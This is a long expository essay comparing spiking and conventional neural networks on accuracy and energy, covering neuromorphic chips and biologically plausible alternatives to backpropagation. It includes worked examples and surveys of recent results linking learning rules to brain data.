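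Spiking networks now recognise photographs well. Spikformer, a spiking transformer from 2022, classified 74.81% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. In 2024 QKFormer reached 85.65% with about as many weights. *To Spike or Not To Spike* (Ottati, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a survey of accelerator chips, lists 80.5% for DeiT-Base, a conventional vision transformer, running at four-bit precision. The training methods differ too much for this comparison to show that spikes help, but spikes clearly don't prevent high accuracy.

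How much the spikes contribute is a separate question. In *STEP*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained several of these networks with the same script. Spikformer scored 73.69% on ImageNet, and a compact QKFormer without its usual optimisations scored 73.88%, so QKFormer's lead seems to depend heavily on size and training.

Shen and colleagues also ran removal tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Transformers rely on attention, which lets each part of an image draw on information from other parts. They froze the weights that control attention at random values. Two of the three spiking transformers lost less than 0.35 percentage points of accuracy and the third improved slightly, while a conventional transformer lost 2.4. But when they cut the convolutional layers at the front of Spikformer from four to one, its accuracy fell from 95.1% to 78.2%. Most of the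 ability to recognise images apparently comes from the convolutions, which don't depend on spikes.

These networks scored best when given the original pixel values at every time step. When Shen and colleagues turned the pixels into spike trains first, Spikformer's accuracy dropped from 95.1% to 82.8% with a rate code and 82.1% with a first-spike code. With only four time steps, either code can distinguish just five brightness levels, so a longer simulation might do better but would use more energy.

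### The energy break-even

The main engineering argument for spikes is energy. A conventional unit needs a multiplication and an addition for each input. A spiking unit's inputs are all 0 or 1, so it only has to add the weight when a spike arrives. If r is the fraction of time steps on which an input fires, the spiking unit uses less energy when

T × r × E_add < E_mac

where E_add is the energy of an addition and E_mac the energy of a multiplication and an addition together. The product T × r is the average number of spikes used to send one value. Shen and colleagues use 0.9 picojoules for an addition and 4.6 for a multiply-and-add, which gives a break-even of 4.6/0.9, or about 5.1 spikes per value. A network with four time steps would always win, even if every unit fired at every step.

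But the chip also has to fetch the numbers it adds. *Comparison of Artificial and Spiking Neural Networks on Digital Hardware* (Davidson and Furber, 2021) accounts for this fetching. Davidson and Furber work at the University of Manchester, where Furber led the development of SpiNNaker, a very large spiking computer, so they had no obvious motive to find against spikes.

They measure energy in units of E, the energy of one addition, which is about 60 femtojoules on the chip they consider. For each connection, a conventional network reads the running total (5E), multiplies (5E), adds (E) and writes the new total back (E), which totals 12E. A spiking network skips the multiplication, which leaves 7E, but it repeats the other steps for every spike. The two networks therefore use equal energy at 12/7, or about 1.7, spikes per value. If they had counted only the arithmetic, and not the reads and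 writes, their figures would have given 6 spikes per value.

Even 1.7 is probably too high. Davidson and Furber say that writing to memory takes about as much energy as reading from it, yet their calculation counts only E for a write. At 5E, the totals become 16E and 11E, and the break-even falls to about 1.45. Adding 5E to both totals for reading the weight lowers it to 21/16, or about 1.3. *SparrowSNN* (2024), a design for classifying heart recordings, independently arrives at 1.7 with different memory sizes.

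At such low spike counts, a rate code can convey very little information. Davidson and Furber conclude that most rate-coded networks won't save energy on digital chips. They instead recommend sparse codes and timing codes, in which each spike conveys more, and cite networks that used as few as 0.24 spikes per neuron to classify an input.

Ottati and colleagues get a similar result from a different calculation. They estimate 24.1 nanojoules for one step of a conventional convolution and 13.1 for a spiking one, but the spiking network uses that energy at every time step. If both networks exploit zeros equally well, the spiking one uses more energy as soon as it needs two steps.

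The survey also lists the power and speed of actual chips made with the same 28-nanometre process, from which we can calculate the energy each used per ImageNet photograph. A conventional chip used about 1.1 millijoules at 76.9% accuracy, while a spiking chip used nearly 2 millijoules at 66.8%. A chip that combined both kinds of processing did best, using about 0.28 millijoules at 77.1%. Spikes may therefore be worth using in some parts of a network, although these chips ran different networks and differed in many other ways.

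### Comparing equals

These estimates mostly use a conventional network with numbers of eight bits or more. A spiking network with five time steps can distinguish only six levels per value, which takes three bits, so a fairer comparison would also reduce the conventional network's numbers to three bits, a step engineers call quantisation. Dampfhoffer and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that memory and data reuse could change the result. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) went further and paired each spiking network with a quantised conventional network that had the same layers, the same weight precision and enough bits to match the spiking network's number of levels.

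This comes close to an ideal removal test, since the twins differ almost only in how they send values. They were almost equally accurate. On ImageNet, for example, a spiking network with ten time steps scored 78.23% and its twin 78.27%. The largest gap among the image networks was 1.7 percentage points, in favour of the twin.

Yan and colleagues then estimated the energy used for arithmetic, memory and moving data around the chip. With five time steps, the spiking network used less energy only if its units fired on fewer than 5.7% of steps, or about 0.3 spikes per value. This threshold depends mostly on the energy needed to move data, and it ranged from 3.4% to 10.8% when they raised or lowered that energy by half. Their typical case assumes that moving one bit takes 3 picojoules as part of a spike and 0.25 in a regular block of data, because each spike needs its own address and routing.

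| What the estimate includes | Break-even in spikes per value | Energy figures from |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.1 | Shen and colleagues |
| Arithmetic | 6 | Davidson and Furber |
| Arithmetic and memory | 1.7, or about 1.3 with every memory access at full cost | Davidson and Furber |
| Arithmetic and memory | 1.7 | *SparrowSNN* |
| Arithmetic, memory and movement of data, against a quantised twin | About 0.3 | Yan and colleagues |

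Few of the networks they tested fired that rarely. On CIFAR-10, an image network with three time steps used 1.3% less energy than its twin, but with seven steps it used more than twice as much. The ImageNet network also used more than twice as much energy as its twin.

Shen and colleagues found a smaller difference. They estimate that a conventional transformer at full precision uses 43.2 millijoules, a spiking one 17.2 and a quantised one 16.5. The spiking network uses less energy on arithmetic than the quantised one but slightly more overall, because it has to store and update every unit's voltage at each step. Its memory use takes 5.6 millijoules, against 0.2 for the quantised network.

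In a brain, each synapse stores its strength where it is used and each membrane holds its own voltage, so neither value has to be fetched from a separate memory. Spikes are efficient in tissue partly because of this local storage, and a chip that copies spikes without it loses much of the benefit.

Two results are more favourable to spikes. *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) compares simulations of two specialised accelerators, one for each kind of network. The spiking one used 2.6 to 2.7 times less energy with 16 time steps and 4.3 to 4.5 times less with four. This doesn't necessarily contradict Yan and colleagues, who note that this spiking accelerator saves energy partly by reducing the energy needed to move spikes. In their own model, spiking networks used less energy in all 12 of one set of comparisons when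 moving a bit took the same energy in both kinds of network, but in only one when it took 12 times as much for a spike. Even with that higher figure, spiking networks using a one-spike timing code came out ahead in five of six comparisons on CIFAR-10 and two of six on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred categories.

The other favourable result concerns signals that unfold over time, where a spiking network can process each moment as it arrives. *Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) compares networks by how many regions they can divide their possible inputs into, a measure of how complicated a function they can compute. For a given capacity, it finds that conventional networks are more efficient only within certain ranges of width, depth and spike rate. However, this comparison uses the theoretical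 maximum number of regions. When the researchers counted regions in small random networks, the number grew much faster with width in the conventional network than in the spiking one, so the theoretical comparison is probably too favourable to spiking networks.

### Spiking language models

Language models are a harder test, because their internal values are rarely zero. In the language models that Yan and colleagues tested, around a third of the units fired at each step. Moving data in regular blocks is then more efficient than sending separate spikes, and the energy ratio is close to

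T / ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the number of time slots a rate code needs, divided by the number of bits in a binary number with the same levels. For a spiking version of Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, at 15 time steps, the formula gives 15/4 = 3.75. Their full calculation gives 3.79, so the spiking version would use almost four times as much energy as its four-bit twin.

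Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*. They converted existing models with 7 to 14 billion weights and report that these use up to 13 times less energy than a conventional four-bit model, with similar performance. Their method first rounds each value to a whole number of spikes, then spreads those spikes over time. Allowing negative spikes halves the number of time steps, and setting small values to zero reduces the firing rate from about 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.1.

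Sparser firing explains some of the disagreement, but the two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 50, so they probably also make very different assumptions about the overhead of moving data. Measurements on a chip would be more convincing than either estimate. In any case, the first step of the conversion is ordinary quantisation, and the spikes transmit whole numbers the model has already computed.

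*SpikingBrain* (2025), the largest example, describes models with 7 and 76 billion weights, adapted from existing open models with less than 2% of the usual training data. About 69% of the spike signals are zero. With an input of 4 million tokens, the smaller model produces its first token more than 100 times faster. But it ran on ordinary graphics processors, and its more efficient form of attention is a likelier source of the speed than the spikes.

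*Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) follows Davidson and Furber's advice by using a sparser code. The model is competitive with its conventional counterpart on language understanding and commonsense reasoning, but clearly worse at predicting text, especially on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Nobody has measured its energy use on a neuromorphic chip. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines spikes with a method that generates several tokens each time the chip loads the weights. It reports large energy savings on translation, but part of the gain comes from loading the weights less often, which conventional models can also do.

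### Chips with and without spikes

IBM has built chips both with and without spikes. TrueNorth, from 2014, has a million spiking neurons and uses about 65 milliwatts, according to Patel and Singh. NorthPole, announced in 2023, also places memory beside computation but replaces spikes with ordinary numbers of two, four or eight bits. Patel and Singh report that it recognises images with up to five times the energy efficiency of an Nvidia H100.

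*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the NorthPole chip works. The chip has 256 cores, each with its own memory, and 224 megabytes of memory in total. All the weights stay on the chip while a network runs, so only the inputs and outputs move on and off it. Sixteen of these chips ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 28,356 tokens per second. Their cards drew 672 watts, or about 24 millijoules per token, excluding the rest of the server.

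The disadvantage is that large models need a lot of chips. DeBole and colleagues use 84 for a model with 8 billion weights and would need 440 for one with 120 billion.

IBM changed much more than the spikes between TrueNorth and NorthPole, so comparing the two chips doesn't isolate the effect of removing spikes. NorthPole still shows that a chip can save a lot of energy by using local memory, as the brain does, without using spikes. *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024) also attributes NorthPole's efficiency to local memory.

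Intel has kept spikes in its Loihi chips but made them less like the brain's. In Loihi 2, a spike can carry a number instead of being all-or-nothing. Each Loihi 2 chip has up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses. Hala Point, a system Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips and has 1.15 billion neurons.

*SpikeMLLM* (2026) describes a language model that ran on several Loihi 2 chips with up to 10 times less energy and four times the throughput of small graphics processors. The result is impressive but a poor argument for biological spikes, because the model's units send 16-bit values. The model avoids most multiplication by limiting its weights to −1, 0 and 1 instead.

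SpiNNaker has a million ordinary processors that simulate spiking neurons in software. Interviewed in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026), the Manchester researcher Oliver Rhodes explains that a processor can sleep until a spike arrives, and that memory sits close to the processors. He acknowledges that this hardware restricts which algorithms one can use. Researchers also use these systems to simulate parts of the brain, and for that the machine has to reproduce spikes, even if another design would recognise photographs more efficiently.

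Copying spikes hasn't reproduced the brain's efficiency either. Patel and Singh describe Darwin Monkey, a Chinese system that runs over 2 billion spiking neurons on about 2,000 watts, or roughly a microwatt per neuron. A human brain uses about 0.2 nanowatts per neuron, around 5,000 times less, and its neurons are far more complicated.

Spiking chips work most efficiently when they receive few signals. An event camera reports only the pixels whose brightness has changed, so it sends almost nothing while the scene is still. Speck, a chip that combines such a camera with a spiking processor, draws 0.42 milliwatts when idle and between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts on typical vision tasks, according to Xu and colleagues. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) cites reductions of up to a thousandfold compared with conventional networks, largely from systems that ignore unchanging input.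 A conventional program that processed every frame in full would waste most of its computation on a still scene, but a processor can also skip zeros and unchanged values in a conventional network. The saving therefore comes from responding only to changes, and all-or-nothing pulses are just one way to do that.

### Which functions need spikes

Living tissue needs spikes to send a signal more than a few millimetres. An artificial part that communicates with living neurons needs them too, as the memory prostheses do.

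Spikes seem unnecessary for recognising images on a digital chip. Yan and colleagues' equivalent quantised networks did the same tasks about as accurately without them, and usually used less energy. The same is probably true of language, though energy estimates conflict and a well-designed spiking chip might still use less. Locating a sound depends on precise arrival times, and watching a quiet scene with little energy depends on ignoring whatever hasn't changed. A machine can do both with ordinary numbers, so an engineer who replaces the spikes needs to keep the timing information and the ability to stay idle.

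The case for spikes is stronger on analog chips. An analog voltage picks up errors as it crosses a chip, much as a graded voltage fades along an axon, and a pulse is easier to restore than an exact voltage. Stanford's chips already use spikes this way, with analog neurons that communicate by sending digital addresses when they fire.

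## Learning rules: what the brain cannot do and chips can

Nearly all the networks described so far, with or without spikes, learned their weights by backpropagation. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that real neurons couldn't learn this way, and few neuroscientists now believe that they carry out the exact procedure. So chips can easily use a learning rule that the brain apparently can't. If the brain gets much the same result as backpropagation indirectly, engineers can ignore how it does so, but if it learns in some other way, a chip that uses backpropagation may be missing something.

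### Backpropagation by hand

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output:

h_i = f(w_i x) and y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

Here f is the common choice described earlier, which turns negative totals into zero. If the correct output is t, we can measure the network's error as

L = ½(y − t)²

Backpropagation works out how L would respond to a small change in each weight. For the output weights, the chain rule gives

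∂L/∂v_i = (y − t) h_i

and for the input weights

∂L/∂w_i = (y − t) v_i f′(w_i x) x

The part (y − t) v_i f′(w_i x) is the error signal for hidden unit i, usually written δ_i. In a deeper network, each layer computes its error signals by multiplying those of the layer above by the weights in between. The algorithm then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L.

Suppose x is 2, the input weights are 0.5 and 0.25, the output weights are 0.6 and −0.4, and the correct output is 1. The hidden units then have the values 1 and 0.5, the output is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, and y − t is −0.6. With a step size of 0.1, the update is:

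| Weight | Old value | Derivative of L | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 0.6 | −0.6 × 1 = −0.6 | 0.66 |
| v₂ | −0.4 | −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3 | −0.37 |
| w₁ | 0.5 | −0.6 × 0.6 × 2 = −0.72 | 0.572 |
| w₂ | 0.25 | −0.6 × (−0.4) × 2 = 0.48 | 0.202 |

The new output is about 0.61, so one step removed a third of the error. The step weakened w₂ because the output was too low and the second hidden unit pushes it down.

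### What neurons seem unable to do

The update to w₂ depends on v₂, the strength of a different synapse one stage further on. That synapse carries signals forward only. A second fibre could carry the error back, but its synapse would also need a strength of −0.4, and would have to change to −0.37 when v₂ did. Researchers call this the weight transport problem. The error signal must also travel without disturbing the neurons it passes through, and *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* points out that known feedback in the brain does disturb them.

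Timing causes more trouble. The input weights can't change until the signal has reached the output and the error has come back, a delay that engineers call update locking. The calculation then needs the values of x and h that produced the error, but by that time the neurons may be responding to something else. A computer keeps the old values in memory.

The storage problem is much worse in a recurrent network, because an error now may result from activity long ago. The standard method, backpropagation through time, records the network's state at every time step and then works backward through the record. Ten seconds of behaviour in one-millisecond steps requires storing 10,000 states.

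None of this is difficult for a digital chip. It stores v₂ once and can use it in either direction.

### Other ways to send the error back

The simplest substitute, feedback alignment, replaces the weights on the backward path with fixed random numbers, and it seems surprising that this works. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2018) write these numbers as a matrix B in *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets*.

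If the random numbers in the small network are 0.3 and 0.5, the error signals become −0.6 × 0.3 = −0.18 and −0.6 × 0.5 = −0.3, whereas backpropagation would give −0.36 and +0.24. The second signal has the wrong sign, so w₂ rises when it should fall. But the output weights still learn correctly because their update doesn't need a backward path. As they change, they come to align with the random numbers. The sum v₁b₁ + v₂b₂ measures this alignment and is positive when the feedback points within 90 degrees of the true direction. It rises from 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02 before the update to 0.198 − 0.185 = 0.013 afterwards, so the feedback goes from slightly misleading to slightly helpful.

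Target propagation sends back a desired activity instead of an error. Each layer has a second set of connections that learns to run the layer in reverse, estimating the hidden activity from the output. To find out what the hidden layer should have done, the network feeds the correct output through this learned inverse g. The inverse is never perfect, though. If a hidden unit's value is 3 and the inverse estimates 2.8, the unit would get a target of 2.8 even when the output was already right. Difference target propagation corrects for this with

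target = h + g(correct output) − g(actual output)

so that a correct output leaves the target at 3.

In predictive coding, separate error neurons compare each unit's value with the value predicted for it, and the mismatch spreads through the network's own activity. To learn, the network holds the output at its correct value and lets the hidden values change until the mismatches balance. In the example, the hidden values settle at about 1.24 and 0.34, which leaves mismatches of 0.237 and −0.158 from their original values. Backpropagation's signals, with the sign reversed to show the desired change, are 0.36 and −0.24. Each is 1.52 times the corresponding mismatch, so the two methods change the input weights in the same proportions. James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz proved that the match becomes exact under certain limiting conditions.

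Equilibrium propagation also lets activity settle, but does it twice. In the first phase the network responds freely, and in the second something nudges its output slightly toward the correct answer. Each connection changes according to

Δw ∝ (1/β)[(h_i h_j with nudge) − (h_i h_j without)]

where β is the strength of the nudge. If two connected units have the values 1 and 0.4 without the nudge, and 1.02 and 0.46 with it, the product rises from 0.40 to about 0.47 and the connection gets stronger. Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio proved that as the nudge becomes infinitely small, this gives the same gradient as backpropagation. The disadvantage is the time it takes to settle, which could be a problem for an animal that has to act quickly.

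Al Mubasher and Awad classify both of these settling methods as free of weight transport. That seems a little generous, because in their standard forms the connections between two units must be equally strong in both directions. However, both units' activities are available at each connection, so a local rule could change the two connections by equal amounts.

### Rules that work at the synapse

The best-known rule that experimenters have actually observed in neurons is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, the synapse gets stronger, and if it fires shortly after, the synapse gets weaker. A common formula for the strengthening is

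Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ)

with τ around 20 milliseconds. A gap of 5 milliseconds then produces 78% of the maximum change and a gap of 40 produces 14%. This rule is entirely local, but it contains nothing about whether the animal did the right thing. Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used it to train a network of 6,400 excitatory neurons that recognised handwritten digits with 95% accuracy, which shows that it can find useful patterns when the patterns are fairly obvious.

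Three-factor rules add information about success. Recent activity leaves a temporary trace at the synapse, and a later signal, such as a burst of dopamine, turns the trace into a lasting change. If every neuron gets the same signal, however, that signal reinforces neurons that got in the way as much as those that helped.

E-prop, developed by Guillaume Bellec and colleagues, gives each neuron its own signal:

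Δw_ij ∝ Σ_t L_i(t) e_ij(t)

Here e_ij is the trace at the synapse and L_i is an error signal sent to neuron i from the output. The trace is updated as the network runs, so nothing has to be replayed in reverse. Al Mubasher and Awad report that e-prop performed almost as well as backpropagation through time at recognising speech sounds, remembering evidence over a delay and playing two Atari games. They also note that only the trace is local, since the error signal still has to come from the output.

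Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, has no backward path. The network processes a real example, such as a picture of a 7 labelled "7", and then a false one, such as the same picture labelled "4". Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its own "goodness", usually the sum of its squared activities, for real examples and lower it for false ones. The layer scales its activity vector to a standard length before passing it on, because otherwise the next layer could distinguish real examples from false ones by length alone. Because each layer can learn without information from the layers above it, the method would suit the imprecise analog chips that Hinton had in mind for mortal computation.

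| Method | What tells a hidden neuron how to change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | The output error, through fixed random connections | Poor results in deep networks on ImageNet |
| Target propagation | A desired activity, through a learned inverse | Fails on ImageNet |
| Predictive coding | A mismatch between its value and a prediction | Many settling steps for each example |
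| Equilibrium propagation | The effect of a small nudge at the output | Two settling phases for each example |
| Spike-timing plasticity | The order of its own and its neighbours' spikes | No information about success |
| E-prop | A personal error signal, combined with a local trace | Only small and medium-sized tests |
| Forward-forward | Its own layer's response to real and false examples | Large loss of accuracy on ImageNet |

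### From digits to ImageNet

For years researchers tested these learning rules mainly on handwritten digits, on which almost any method works. Bartunov and colleagues tried feedback alignment and several versions of target propagation on harder tasks, including ImageNet. Their networks had local receptive fields but no weight sharing. Many methods did well on digits, but none could train a large network on ImageNet effectively. Feedback alignment reached about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy, according to Al Mubasher and Awad.

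Bartunov and colleagues argue that a theory of the brain should have to pass such a test, although this isn't obvious. They reason that people learn many difficult things that evolution could not have prepared them for, and that a weak learning rule couldn't explain this. They allow three interpretations of the failure: the existing rules need improvement, researchers need new rules, or people succeed because of something other than the learning rule, such as what they inherit.

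Xiao and colleagues soon showed that the failure was partly due to the choice of tests. They put weight sharing back and added sign-symmetry, a method in which each backward connection copies the sign but not the size of the forward one. Their main network was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers.

| Training method for ResNet-18 | Error on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 33.1% |
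| Sign-symmetry | 37.9% |
| Feedback alignment, with backpropagation for the last layer | 73.0% |
| Feedback alignment | 90.5% |

This is close to a removal test on the backward weights. Keeping only their signs (sign-symmetry) added about five percentage points of error, while replacing both signs and sizes with random numbers added 57. In another network, AlexNet, sign-symmetry did slightly better than backpropagation (47.6% error against 49.2%). Xiao and colleagues suggest that growing axons could find the right partners by chemical signals. Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, so a backward connection that starts with the right sign could keep it for life. Xiao and colleagues don't claim that anyone has found the brain wired this way.

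Later methods let the backward weights learn. The weight mirror, developed by Mohamed Akrout and colleagues, uses the fact that a strong connection makes two neurons' activities more alike. From time to time the sending neurons fire at random, and each backward synapse adjusts itself to the correlation between the two cells. If the random activity has variance σ² and each input is independent of the others, the average product of the activities is

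E[x_i y_j] = σ² w_ji

so the backward synapse can learn the forward weight without any access to it.

Kolen–Pollack learning is simpler. The forward and backward weights receive the same changes, and both shrink slightly at each update, so any initial difference between them fades. If they shrink by 0.1% each time, 37% of the difference remains after a thousand updates.

These methods are nearly as accurate as backpropagation. Al Mubasher and Awad report that on ResNet-50, a deeper version of the same network, the error on ImageNet was 23.4% with the weight mirror, 23.9% with Kolen–Pollack learning and 22.9% with backpropagation. Product feedback alignment, by Ji-An Li and Marcus Benna, sends the error back through an extra stage, so that two sets of connections together replace one matched set. With ResNet-18, its best version reached 69.30% accuracy, against 69.69% for backpropagation.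 An exact copy of the forward weights therefore isn't essential for recognising photographs. But all of these networks still have a dedicated path for errors, and they leave most of the timing and storage problems unsolved.

Methods without such a path have done much worse. The best forward-forward result that Al Mubasher and Awad found for their August 2026 survey is 26.21% accuracy on full ImageNet, while a standard ResNet-50 trained by backpropagation gets 76.21%. They conclude that no strictly local learning rule has matched backpropagation on full ImageNet or on GPT-type language models. They call a rule strictly local if it sends no error signal of any kind back through the network, not even a random one.

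*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (2026) combines predictive coding with equilibrium propagation, and the survey lists no full ImageNet result for either method. Success on ImageNet could count against the survey's conclusion, depending on the definition, because each connection uses only the activity at its two ends, but the influence of the correct answer still travels back from the output through that activity.

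### Language models trained in blocks

Engineers have their own reasons to avoid backpropagation. A chip that holds one part of a large model has to store that part's activations until the error returns from the other parts. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) suggests that local rules could reduce the traffic between chips and let layers learn at the same time, if the hardware suited them.

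Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, divided language models into blocks and trained each block to predict the next word on its own, with no error signal passing between blocks. For a 400-million-weight model in four blocks, the best version's loss was 0.062 higher than with normal training, which makes its perplexity (roughly, the number of words the model is choosing between) about 6% worse. Using four blocks instead of two more than doubled the gap. In the 125-million-weight model, the first block did almost as well as the entire stack. Each block had apparently learned to make its own prediction rather than to produce output useful to the next block.

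In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) largely overcame this problem in models with up to 2 billion weights. Every block in their system makes its predictions through a copy of the final block's output weights, so the earlier blocks learn representations that the final block can use. Average accuracy on six tests stayed within one percentage point of backpropagation's, and training ran up to 1.44 times as fast with the same division into stages.

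Neither system solves the brain's problem, because each block contains several layers and ordinary backpropagation runs inside it. SOLO also copies a large table of weights from one part of the network to another, which synapses can't do. SOLO shows that an engineer can drop one of backpropagation's requirements by relying more on another of silicon's advantages.

Al Mubasher and Awad note that two neuromorphic chips, Intel's Loihi and the European BrainScaleS-2, support on-chip learning, but only by local rules. Engineers therefore usually train large spiking networks on graphics processors and then transfer the weights to the chip.

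### Error signals in the cortex

Several theories propose that a neuron could handle ordinary signals and error signals at the same time by receiving them in different places. The large pyramidal cells of the cortex have one set of dendrites near the cell body and another, the apical dendrites, far above it. Sensory signals arrive mainly at the lower set, and signals from higher brain areas arrive mainly at the upper set.

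In the model in *A neuronal least-action principle for real-time learning in cortical circuits*, the voltage in the apical dendrites is

e = B u_above − W u_inter

The first term is the activity of the layer above, which arrives through fixed random connections as in feedback alignment. The second comes from nearby inhibitory cells that learn to cancel the predictable part of the first. The remainder is an error that the synapses lower down can use immediately. The cell doesn't need a separate backward phase or a record of its earlier activity.

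*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes another model of this kind and suggests that learning to produce a particular output requires error information from higher layers. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, describes two types of inhibitory cell in the cortex. One inhibits the apical dendrites and the other inhibits the first type, which could allow learning only when the result matters. These cells make the theory anatomically plausible, although they could have other functions.

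Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*. They connected two groups of neurons in a mouse's cortex, with four or five cells in each, to a display. Activity in one group turned a pattern on the screen toward its target, and activity in the other turned it away. The two groups were mixed in the same tissue, so a general reward signal would have reached both equally. Signals in the apical dendrites differed in sign between the two groups and predicted how each cell's activity would change with learning. When the researchers disturbed these signals with light, the mice learned less well.

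This is good evidence that cortical neurons can receive individual instructions, and it counts against theories in which learning depends only on a general broadcast of success or failure. It is weaker evidence for anything like backpropagation. The experimenters' computer connected these neurons to the screen, so no fibre in the brain could have carried that connection's weights backward, and the mice must have discovered each group's effect some other way. The experiment also tested only cells one step from the outcome, while backpropagation is most useful for cells that affect the outcome through many others.

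### Comparing learning rules with brain scans

Another approach is to train identical networks with different learning rules and see which one ends up most like a brain. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, did this with a small convolutional network and brain scans of three people looking at 720 pictures. To compare the network with a brain area, one calculates how differently each responds to the two pictures in every possible pair. The network resembles the area if both sets of differences rank the pairs in a similar order.

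An untrained network with random weights matched V1, the first cortical area to process vision, better than the other networks did. Its correlation with the scans was 0.053, compared with 0.022 for the network trained by backpropagation. If this result were right, the learning rule would hardly matter for early vision, because the architecture would account for most of the resemblance to V1.

The result has not held up well. *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (Leutenegger, 2026) found that the untrained network's lead vanished when the pictures had the same low resolution as the training images. A single number for each picture's brightness matched V1 as well as the untrained network did. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (Leutenegger, 2026) had reported that local rules preserve more of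 a network's similarity to V1 than backpropagation does, but Leutenegger later withdrew this claim because a software fault had produced it.

*Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (Leutenegger, November 2026) is a reanalysis that traces much of the untrained network's advantage to whether the analysis first subtracts the average response of each part of the scan. The reanalysis also used a different method, fitting each network's activity to the scans and testing how well it predicted responses to new pictures. By that method, the network trained with backpropagation beat the untrained one in both collections of scans, including in all eight people in the second. In the first collection, it also beat the networks trained with feedback alignment, predictive coding and spike-timing plasticity. But a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better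 than any of the networks.

The results are more consistent for a higher visual area that responds to objects. Networks trained with backpropagation, predictive coding or spike-timing plasticity all matched this area better than untrained networks did, with no clear differences among the three. Learning evidently makes a network more like this part of the brain, but so far we can't tell from the scans which rule the brain uses. A network trained by backpropagation could resemble the cortex even if the brain learns by a different rule, since two rules may lead to the same solution to the same task.

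### Approximate gradients or another kind of learning

One interpretation of these results is that the brain estimates gradients. Backpropagation and the brain would then both tell each neuron roughly which way to change, and would differ only in their circuitry. The mathematics of predictive coding and equilibrium propagation shows that local changes can add up to something very close to a gradient, and the results with weight mirrors and sign-symmetry show that learning can work with a rough estimate. The mouse experiment suggests that at least some cortical neurons get signals of the right kind. If so, an engineer could use backpropagation and lose nothing, and the random feedback, settling phases and error neurons would be incidental.

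The other reading is that the brain learns in a way none of these methods captures. The main reason to suspect this is that the brain needs so little data. Moon and colleagues trained even their smallest language model on 2.7 billion tokens. A child probably hears about 100 million words by the early teens, yet commands language far better than a model of that size. Etter adds that brains keep learning while they work, whereas artificial networks usually train first and tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones.

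More evidence supports the first reading, at least for networks that learn to recognise things. If one of the known local rules explained how the brain learns from little data, that rule should do well when data is scarce, and none did in Leutenegger's comparison. All the networks trained on the same 8,000 small photographs. Backpropagation reached 75.0% accuracy, spike-timing plasticity 57.4%, predictive coding 56.7% and feedback alignment 38.8%, even though backpropagation trained the final layers of the spike-timing and predictive-coding networks. The comparison used simple versions of the rules and one run of each, but the differences are large.

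The brain may still use an undiscovered learning rule that is better than backpropagation. Its ability to learn from few examples could also have other sources, such as the wiring that evolution provides before learning begins, or an animal's freedom to choose what to look at next. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a brain-like rule that learns more than backpropagation does from the same examples in the same network.

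## How much detail a copied neuron or nervous system needs

Nearly all the networks in those learning experiments consist of point neurons, which leave out a cell's branches and most of its chemistry. If the brain's algorithms depend on those missing parts, a network of point neurons will lack something they need, whatever rule trains it. Researchers have studied this problem by measuring how complicated a single cell is and by simulating whole nervous systems with very simple cells.

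### One cell as a deep network

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), Beniaguev, Segev and London measured a neuron's complexity by the size of the artificial network needed to imitate it. The neuron they imitated was a detailed simulation of a large pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with 12 ion channels in each compartment of its dendrites. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the simulated dendrites and trained networks to predict, for every millisecond, the cell's voltage and whether it would spike.

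In a trial run, a network with a single hidden unit was enough to imitate a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Imitating the pyramidal cell took seven layers of 128 units each. That network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage and predicted its spikes with an AUC of 0.991. If we pick at random one millisecond in which the cell spiked and one in which it didn't, the AUC is the probability that the network gave the first a higher chance of a spike. The published version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), reports that five to eight layers are needed.

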